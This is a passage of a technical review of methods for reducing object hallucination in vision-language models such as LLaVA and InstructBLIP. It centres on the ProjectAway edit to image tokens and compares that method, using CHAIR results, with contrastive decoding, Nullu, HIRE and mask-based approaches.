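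In one example of replacement, InstructBLIP's original caption for an aerial photograph of a coastline mentions boats and several people. After an edit guided by internal confidence, the new caption mentions neither but describes several cars on the coastal road. The photograph is not from COCO and has no labels, so the paper does not establish whether the cars are actually in the image.

Other ways of changing a model or its input can have the same effect. In an example from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), fine-tuning removed a hallucinated oven from the caption of a kitchen but introduced another object that was not there. Che and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to images that reliably cause hallucinations. LLaVA then named fewer hallucinated objects, partly because its captions became shorter, but most of those it named were new.

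The removal rate alone therefore overstates the benefit to the user, and the total number of hallucinated objects is a better measure. One could label the new caption and edit again, but Nick Jiang and colleagues do not report a second round.

### Choosing the layers

Nick Jiang and colleagues chose the edit's three settings, the two layers and the weight, using 500 COCO training images whose captions contained at least one hallucination. They tried every pair of layers from −1 to 31, where −1 means the vectors that enter the language model, and rejected any pair that lowered the number of real objects. Layer numbers probably start at 0, so layer 19 would be the twentieth.

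For LLaVA, the best pair was $l^I = 19$ and $l^T = 21$, which reduced hallucinations by 25.7%. The reduction was nearly as large on the main test's 5,000 images, so the choice does not seem to depend on chance features of the smaller sample. Many other pairs of middle layers also worked.

InstructBLIP was much more sensitive to the choice of layers. Most pairs made it lose real objects. The best pair, $l^I = 1$ and $l^T = 2$, was right at the start and reduced hallucinations by 38.5%. Nick Jiang and colleagues say the reason for the narrow range is not fully understood. They suggest that LLaVA's language model, which was fine-tuned on images, may align image tokens with text better than InstructBLIP's, which was not.

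Research on other models that keep the language model unchanged partly supports this. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) finds that their image tokens resemble the model's representations of text only in the middle and later layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) finds that image tokens enter nearly at right angles to text tokens and merge with them over the layers.

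But if this were also true of InstructBLIP, the edit should work best in later layers. At layer 1, $k \cdot t$ would be small and the edit would change little. That might explain why the edit does not harm real objects at that layer, but not why it removes 83% of hallucinated ones.

Image and text may be better aligned in early layers than these studies suggest. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3's text vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" and adjusted an image until its representation pointed the same way. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images had recognisable features of the target animal, activity or season. Gemma 3 is a different model from InstructBLIP, but the result shows that a word's direction can be meaningful for images as early as the first layer.

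The number of image tokens may also matter. InstructBLIP has 32, and each can combine information from many parts of the picture, so an edit aimed at one object is more likely than in LLaVA to damage information about others.

Nick Jiang and colleagues chose $l^I = 24$ and $l^T = 22$ for both LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 based on a few examples and the settings that had worked elsewhere, without running a full search.

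### Choosing the weight

Nick Jiang and colleagues then kept the best layers and varied the weight $\alpha$ on the same 500 images. Higher weights removed more of the targeted objects and reduced total hallucinations, so plain orthogonalisation is not the most effective setting.

At very high weights, the captions turned into nonsense that mentioned no objects, real or hallucinated, so the removal rate looked perfect. Nick Jiang and colleagues therefore used only weights that did not lower the number of real objects mentioned.

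This check uses a total, so it would miss a caption that loses its main subject if another caption gains a real object. It also covers only COCO's 80 categories, so a caption could lose a correct description of what people are doing, or mention a lamp that isn't there, without changing the count.

### Names, attributes and sentences

The direction $t$ comes from the last token of the object's name, which is meant to capture the meaning of the whole name. In "hot dog", the last token can take in information from "hot" through attention, so its vector can differ from that of "dog" alone. The last token probably captures the full name better at layer 21, which LLaVA uses, than at layer 2, which InstructBLIP uses. At layer 2, the vector may still mostly represent "dog", so removing a hallucinated hot dog could also affect a real dog.

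Some single words have the same problem. Che and colleagues note that LLaVA's tokenizer splits "microwave" into "mic", "row" and "ave". InstructBLIP is also built on Vicuna, so its direction for a microwave would come from the fragment "ave" at layer 2. Nick Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the direction is only approximate for names with several tokens, but they don't report removal rates for those names separately.

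They also tried the edit on attributes. In selected examples, it corrected InstructBLIP's wrong answers about the colours and numbers of objects, with the same settings as before, but no success rate is given. Attributes also raise a difficulty that objects do not, since subtracting "green" to correct the colour of someone's hair could also remove it from a green jacket. Similarly, subtracting "dog" to correct a count that includes a nonexistent second dog could also remove the real one, because both have the same direction.

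Nick Jiang and colleagues did not test removing whole sentences, and they expect it to be difficult for long or abstract sentences that describe how objects interact. Suppose a caption describes a man standing next to a horse as riding it. The last token of "a man riding a horse" is "horse", so the edit might weaken the representation of the horse, which is really in the image, and leave the mistake about riding.

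## Choosing what to remove with the score

Those tests used CHAIR's labels to decide what to edit out. A user's own photographs have no labels, so Nick Jiang and colleagues also tried letting internal confidence choose the objects:

1. Ask the model to describe the image in detail, and let it write a caption.
2. Compute the internal confidence of each object in the caption.
3. Mark every object that scores below a threshold, which is 20% for InstructBLIP, 10% for LLaVA-1.5, 40% for LLaVA-NeXT and 30% for Cambrian-1.
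4. Use ProjectAway to subtract the directions of all the marked objects from the image tokens.
5. Let the model write a new caption from the edited tokens.

For the photograph of the man and the girl on horseback, "girl" scores 29.65% in LLaVA-1.5. Only "dining table" scores below the 10% threshold, so the edit targets only the table.

### Accepting false alarms

Each model has one threshold for all 80 COCO categories, so the procedure will often mark real objects whose names decode badly, such as "person". Nick Jiang and colleagues accept this because the edit seldom removes a real object from the caption. They describe their threshold as favouring precision over recall, with real objects as the positive class, which means that it marks most hallucinated objects but also some real ones.

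A rough calculation supports this choice. Of 100 objects in LLaVA's captions, about 25 are hallucinated, and by the earlier estimate a detector that catches 20 of them also flags 29 real ones. ProjectAway removes 72.8% of hallucinated objects and 8.3% of real ones for LLaVA. At those rates, applying it to the flagged objects would remove about 15 hallucinated objects and 2 real ones.

The loss of real objects could be somewhat higher, because the 8.3% is an average over all real objects. The detector flags those with the weakest traces in the image tokens, and these may be easier to remove than, say, a large horse in the middle of the picture.

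False alarms do more harm when an editor deletes the flagged objects from the text. Zohrabi and colleagues mark each flagged object in the finished caption and ask GPT-5 to delete only those objects, changing as little else as possible. This should avoid the new hallucinations that come with rewriting the caption, but it removes every real object that the detector flags, which would be 29 in the example instead of 2. Internal confidence would need a lower threshold for this kind of editing.

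### Results on 500 COCO images

Nick Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 500 validation images, using beam search with five candidate captions. They compared it with four ways of generating captions without an edit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, and nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens. The other two are plain beam search and OPERA, which adds a penalty to beam search when the model's attention shows a pattern that often precedes hallucinations.

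| Model | Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of mentions | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Greedy | 57.0% | 23.3% | 512 |
| InstructBLIP | Nucleus | 58.0% | 24.0% | 508 |
| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 53.4% | 14.6% | 564 |
| InstructBLIP | OPERA | 45.6% | 13.9% | 472 |
| InstructBLIP | Detect and edit | 43.8% | 12.5% | 419 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Greedy | 49.2% | 14.2% | 532 |
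| LLaVA-1.5 | Nucleus | 55.8% | 17.1% | 618 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Beam search | 52.4% | 15.0% | 583 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 44.8% | 12.8% | 462 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Detect and edit | 42.0% | 12.2% | 444 |

The headings of the two CHAIR columns appear to be swapped in the published table, so the table above corrects them. As printed, they would mean that 52.4% of the objects LLaVA mentions are hallucinated, compared with 14.6% in the same paper's larger test. The arithmetic also suggests a swap, because a share of 500 captions must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. The column labeled as the share of captions includes values that are not, such as 23.3% and 17.1%, while all ten values in the column labeled as the share of objects are.

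The procedure produced 26% fewer hallucinated objects than plain beam search for InstructBLIP and 24% fewer for LLaVA. The reductions were smaller compared with greedy decoding, at 18% and 17%, because greedy decoding produced fewer hallucinated objects than beam search.

The advantage over OPERA is 11% for InstructBLIP and 4% for LLaVA. For LLaVA, that is 18 hallucinated objects, or 14 captions out of 500, which could easily be due to the choice of images. The difference from beam search is 52 captions, which is too large for the choice of images to explain.

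Nick Jiang and colleagues write that the reduction is similar to the one they achieved with CHAIR's labels. This is true of the number of hallucinated objects for LLaVA, which fell by 23% with labels. For InstructBLIP, that number fell by 41% with labels but only 26% without. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by only 10 points without labels for both models, compared with 21 points with labels for InstructBLIP and 16 for LLaVA.

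Surprisingly, InstructBLIP loses more, even though internal confidence is a better detector on that model. False alarms may do more damage on InstructBLIP. When the researchers deliberately edited out all the real objects, the number of hallucinated ones rose by 12% in InstructBLIP and 5% in LLaVA.

Some of the improvement may also come from captions that mention fewer objects. Dividing the number of hallucinated objects by their share of all mentions gives the total number of mentions. That total falls from about 3,860 with beam search to 3,350 after the edit for InstructBLIP, and from 3,890 to 3,640 for LLaVA. Mentions of real objects would then have dropped by about 11% for InstructBLIP and 3% for LLaVA. This assumes that the counts and the shares both include repeated mentions, so the captions may have lost repetitions rather than whole objects. Nick Jiang and colleagues do not report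 recall, the share of the objects in the image that the captions mention, for either model in this test.

### LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1

They do report it for the two stronger models, which they tested on the same 500 images:

| Model | Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of mentions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Beam search | 23.8% | 6.8% | 63.12% |
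| LLaVA-NeXT | Detect and edit | 17.2% | 5.52% | 63.12% |
| Cambrian-1 | Beam search | 9.2% | 3.27% | 53.28% |
| Cambrian-1 | Detect and edit | 6.6% | 2.7% | 53.28% |

The number of captions with a hallucinated object fell by about 28% for both LLaVA-NeXT (from 119 to 86) and Cambrian-1 (from 46 to 33). These percentage reductions are larger than those for the two older models, although the difference for Cambrian-1 is only 13 captions.

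In both models, recall is the same to the second decimal place before and after the edits. A set of 500 COCO images contains roughly 1,500 objects to mention, so one object more or fewer would change recall by about 0.07 points. The edited captions must therefore mention exactly as many real objects as the originals. This is possible if the edits changed few mentions of real objects, but it is an odd coincidence for captions that the models wrote from scratch.

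### The cost of a "free lunch"

The method needs no training or external models, which is why Nick Jiang and colleagues call it a "free lunch", but it does need more computation. The model has to finish one caption before its objects can be scored, and then write another. On LLaVA, the second caption would add about 1.9 seconds at the speed Lai and colleagues measured, and computing the scores would add up to 1.2 seconds.

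One could skip the second caption when no object scores below the threshold, but this may be rare. Nick Jiang and colleagues print the scores for twelve captions, and eleven of these contain at least one object below the threshold. They chose the captions as illustrations, so the proportion could be lower in ordinary use.

OPERA is probably slower still. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Nullu* that their method, which is as fast as unedited LLaVA, was seven times as fast as OPERA.

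The method also needs some labelled data. Nick Jiang and colleagues used 500 labelled images to choose the layers and the weight for the two older models, but they do not explain how they chose the four thresholds. The method still worked on LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 without a full search of the settings, so a new model may not need one.

The edit also changes parts of the caption other than the marked objects. In one example, the original caption describes a person with one hand on a skateboard lying on the ground, with a chair and a dining table in the background. The edited caption drops the chair and the table, but it also describes the person as holding the skateboard. CHAIR would not measure this second change, because both captions mention a person and a skateboard.

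Similar changes occur outside COCO. Nick Jiang and colleagues tried the procedure on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 varied images that includes the coastline photograph whose edited caption gained several cars. For a picture of a pier on a lake, the edit removed several boats from InstructBLIP's caption and added that the pier seems to be a popular fishing spot.

### Contrastive decoding

Many other methods leave the hidden vectors alone and change the probabilities of the next word. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with an input that makes hallucinations more likely, such as a noisy image. It then combines the two sets of logits, $z$ and $z'$:

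$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\gamma)\,z - \gamma\,z'\big)$$

The method favours words that depend on the image. Suppose "fork" has a logit of 6 with both the clean and the noisy image, while "plate" has 5.5 with the clean image and 3 with the noisy one. Normally the model would write "fork". With $\gamma = 1$, the combined logits are 6 for "fork" and 8 for "plate", so the model writes "plate".

Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that changing every step can also spoil correct captions and introduce new hallucinations. They therefore trained a small classifier to decide when contrastive decoding is needed. It uses the attention of the words leading up to an object, which they found was more spread out before hallucinated objects than before real ones.

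Hu and colleagues' method keeps everything the model wrote before the intervention, while Nick Jiang and colleagues' procedure replaces the whole caption. But Hu and colleagues' classifier needs labelled captions for training, and it relies on attention, which can reflect an object's position in the caption. Their training data also leaves out real objects that come after the first hallucinated one, because the model's text may already be unreliable by then. The remaining real objects therefore come earlier on average, which strengthens the link between position and hallucination.

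### Editing the weights

Nullu, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the model once and then uses it for every image. They start with pairs of descriptions of the same image, one correct and one with likely but absent objects added. At each layer from 16 to 32, they subtract the average hidden vector of the correct description from that of the hallucinated one. Singular value decomposition then finds the four directions that account for most of these differences. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the new weights of the layer's feed-forward network are

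$$W' = (I - VV^\top)\,W$$

With the new weights, the part of the input along the four directions no longer affects the output. If $V$ had the single column $t/\lVert t\rVert$, the matrix $I - VV^\top$ would do the same as ProjectAway with $\alpha = 1$, except that it would also apply when the dot product is negative. But Nullu's directions represent hallucinated descriptions in general, not one object, so it needs no detector or second caption.

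Nullu reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained a hallucinated object from 20.4% to 15.2%. The share varied with the number of directions removed, and was 20.2% with two and 17.8% with eight. Some of this variation may be noise, because the share for unedited LLaVA varied by almost 3 points between repetitions of the test.

These captions had at most 64 tokens, so the percentages aren't comparable to those for longer captions. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) points out that CHAIR results depend heavily on length, so it reports them separately for limits of 64 and 512 tokens.

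A fixed set of directions may not suit every image. *Beyond Global Editing* (Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026) groups the differences between correct and hallucinated descriptions into clusters and finds separate directions for each cluster. For a new image, it compares the model's hidden vectors with those for a partly masked copy and uses the difference to set each cluster's weight. This adapts the edit to the image but is slower than Nullu.

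Weight editing may also make captions less complete. *Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs* (2025) tested Nullu and the paper's own weight-editing method on LLaVA-1.5. Both had lower hallucination rates than all the decoding methods tested, but plain beam search had the highest recall, at 78.8%.

### Generating a picture of the caption

Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, avoid having to detect hallucinated objects by giving the model's caption to an image generator. If the caption mentions birds that are not in the photograph, the generated picture will probably show them. The method then adds a little of the original image's representation $f(I)$ to the image tokens and subtracts a little of the generated picture's representation $f(I')$:

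$$k' = k + 0.1\,f(I) - 0.1\,f(I')$$

Real objects appear in both pictures, so their contributions should roughly cancel, while the hallucinated birds appear only in the picture that the edit subtracts. The cancellation cannot be exact because the generator may place the objects differently.

On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 47.8% when Shi and colleagues edited layer 3, and recall fell by only 1 point. The result depends heavily on the layer, since the share was 52.0% when they edited layer 2 and 53.6% when they edited layer 4. On InstructBLIP, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by just 1 point, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated rose slightly.

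The largest improvement was on LLaVA-NeXT, where the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 22.4% to 6.6%. But the captions became 29% shorter and recall fell from 64.4% to 60.2%, so some of the improvement probably comes from shorter, less complete captions. In a similar example from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, the method that removed a hallucinated oven kept the refrigerator and the sink but made the caption shorter and less fluent.

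To take recall into account, Shi and colleagues combine it with the hallucination rates in one number:

$$\mathrm{HAR} = \frac{2qr}{q+r}$$

Here $r$ is recall and $q$ is 1 minus the average of the two CHAIR rates. On LLaVA-NeXT, their method raises HAR from 0.736 to 0.738. Applying the same formula to Nick Jiang and colleagues' results for ProjectAway gives an increase from 0.723 to 0.737. ProjectAway removed fewer hallucinations but kept recall the same, so it improved the captions more by this measure. The two tests used different baselines, so the improvements are more informative than the final values.

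### Training an editor

HIRE, introduced in *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), edits the hidden vectors of text tokens but not image tokens. It uses two small trained networks, an editor and a router. The editor is trained on pairs of hidden vectors for the same text, one from a clean image and one from a noisy image. It computes a change to each token's vector that should make hallucination less likely. The router uses the token's first-layer vector to determine whether to apply the editor.

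On LLaVA-1.5, HIRE lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.3% to 30.2%. It needed 15% more computation than the unedited model, compared with 59% more when it edited every token. Most tokens are words such as "in" or "on" that are unlikely to cause a hallucination, so the router can skip them and save computation with almost no loss of accuracy.

On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with its own object annotations, HIRE raised the share of annotated objects that the captions mentioned from 44.5% to 49.9%. Unlike ProjectAway, HIRE needs training. Suo and colleagues trained the editor on 2,000 COCO examples and the router on 8,000. The router learns from captions ranked by their CHAIR scores, so it may also learn CHAIR's mistakes.

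### Masking the image or overriding the text

Wang and colleagues correct hallucinations that come from the image differently from those that come from the text. After finding a suspect word with their Logit-Lens Consistency Check, they cover the parts of the image that the word attended to most and generate the caption again. If the word disappears, they conclude that an ambiguous region caused the hallucination and keep the new caption.

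If the word is still there, they attribute it to language patterns, such as the tendency to mention a microwave in a kitchen. They then generate the caption once more, mixing two sets of logits at each step:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\lambda)\,z_{\mathrm{vis}} + \lambda\,z_{\mathrm{mask}}\big)$$

The logits $z_{\mathrm{mask}}$ are the model's predictions for the masked image, and $z_{\mathrm{vis}}$ comes from decoding the most-attended image token with the logit lens. Suppose "microwave" and "oven" have logits of 6 and 5 in $z_{\mathrm{mask}}$, and 1 and 4 in $z_{\mathrm{vis}}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixed logits are 3.5 and 4.5, so the model writes "oven".

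In LLaVA's descriptions of 500 images, masking removed about two thirds of the hallucinations. That fraction may overstate how many come from ambiguous regions, because hallucinated objects can disappear after almost any change to the image. Wang and colleagues do not report how many disappear when they mask a random region.

Together, the two remedies reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, the share of annotated objects that the captions mentioned stayed about the same, at 51.2% compared with 51.0%. With the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell less, from 31.4% to 24.0%.

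Che and colleagues also remove parts of the image by setting image tokens to zero. On average, they zero only 9 of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 41 of the 2,880 in LLaVA-NeXT.

### ProjectAway as a baseline

The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. All the captions are long except those for Nullu, which had at most 64 tokens.

| Method | What it changes | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of mentions | Work for each image |
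|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence and ProjectAway | image tokens | 52.4% → 42.0% | 15.0% → 12.2% | two captions |
| Shi and colleagues | image tokens | 53.0% → 47.8% | 14.0% → 12.7% | two captions and a generated picture |
| HIRE | text tokens | 51.3% → 30.2% | 16.8% → 9.7% | one caption, with 15% more computation |
| Wang and colleagues | image and output probabilities | 49.8% → 26.8% | 20.4% → 10.0% | up to three captions |
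| Nullu | weights | 20.4% → 15.2% | 7.1% → 5.3% | one caption |

Yang, Shi and Wang and their colleagues do not include ProjectAway in their CHAIR comparisons. Suo and colleagues do, but their figures for it match the original ones exactly, and they say they took results from earlier papers, so this does not appear to be an independent replication. In a second table, they list 43.8% and 12.5% for ProjectAway on LLaVA, but these are the original figures for InstructBLIP.

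All four studies that used long captions report OPERA's results for LLaVA-1.5, so their methods can be compared indirectly. In the original test, the share of captions with a hallucinated object was 3 percentage points lower with ProjectAway than with OPERA. In the other three studies, the method of Shi and colleagues only matched OPERA, HIRE's share was 15 points lower, and the method of Wang and colleagues was 16 points lower. OPERA's own share ranged from 42.9% to 47.8% across the four studies, so small differences mean little, but the gap between ProjectAway and the two strongest methods is much larger than that range.

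Suo and colleagues also combined HIRE with ProjectAway. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 30.2% with HIRE alone to 27.6%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 9.7% to 8.3%. The two methods edit different tokens, so they could plausibly complement each other, although the first improvement amounts to only 13 captions out of 500.
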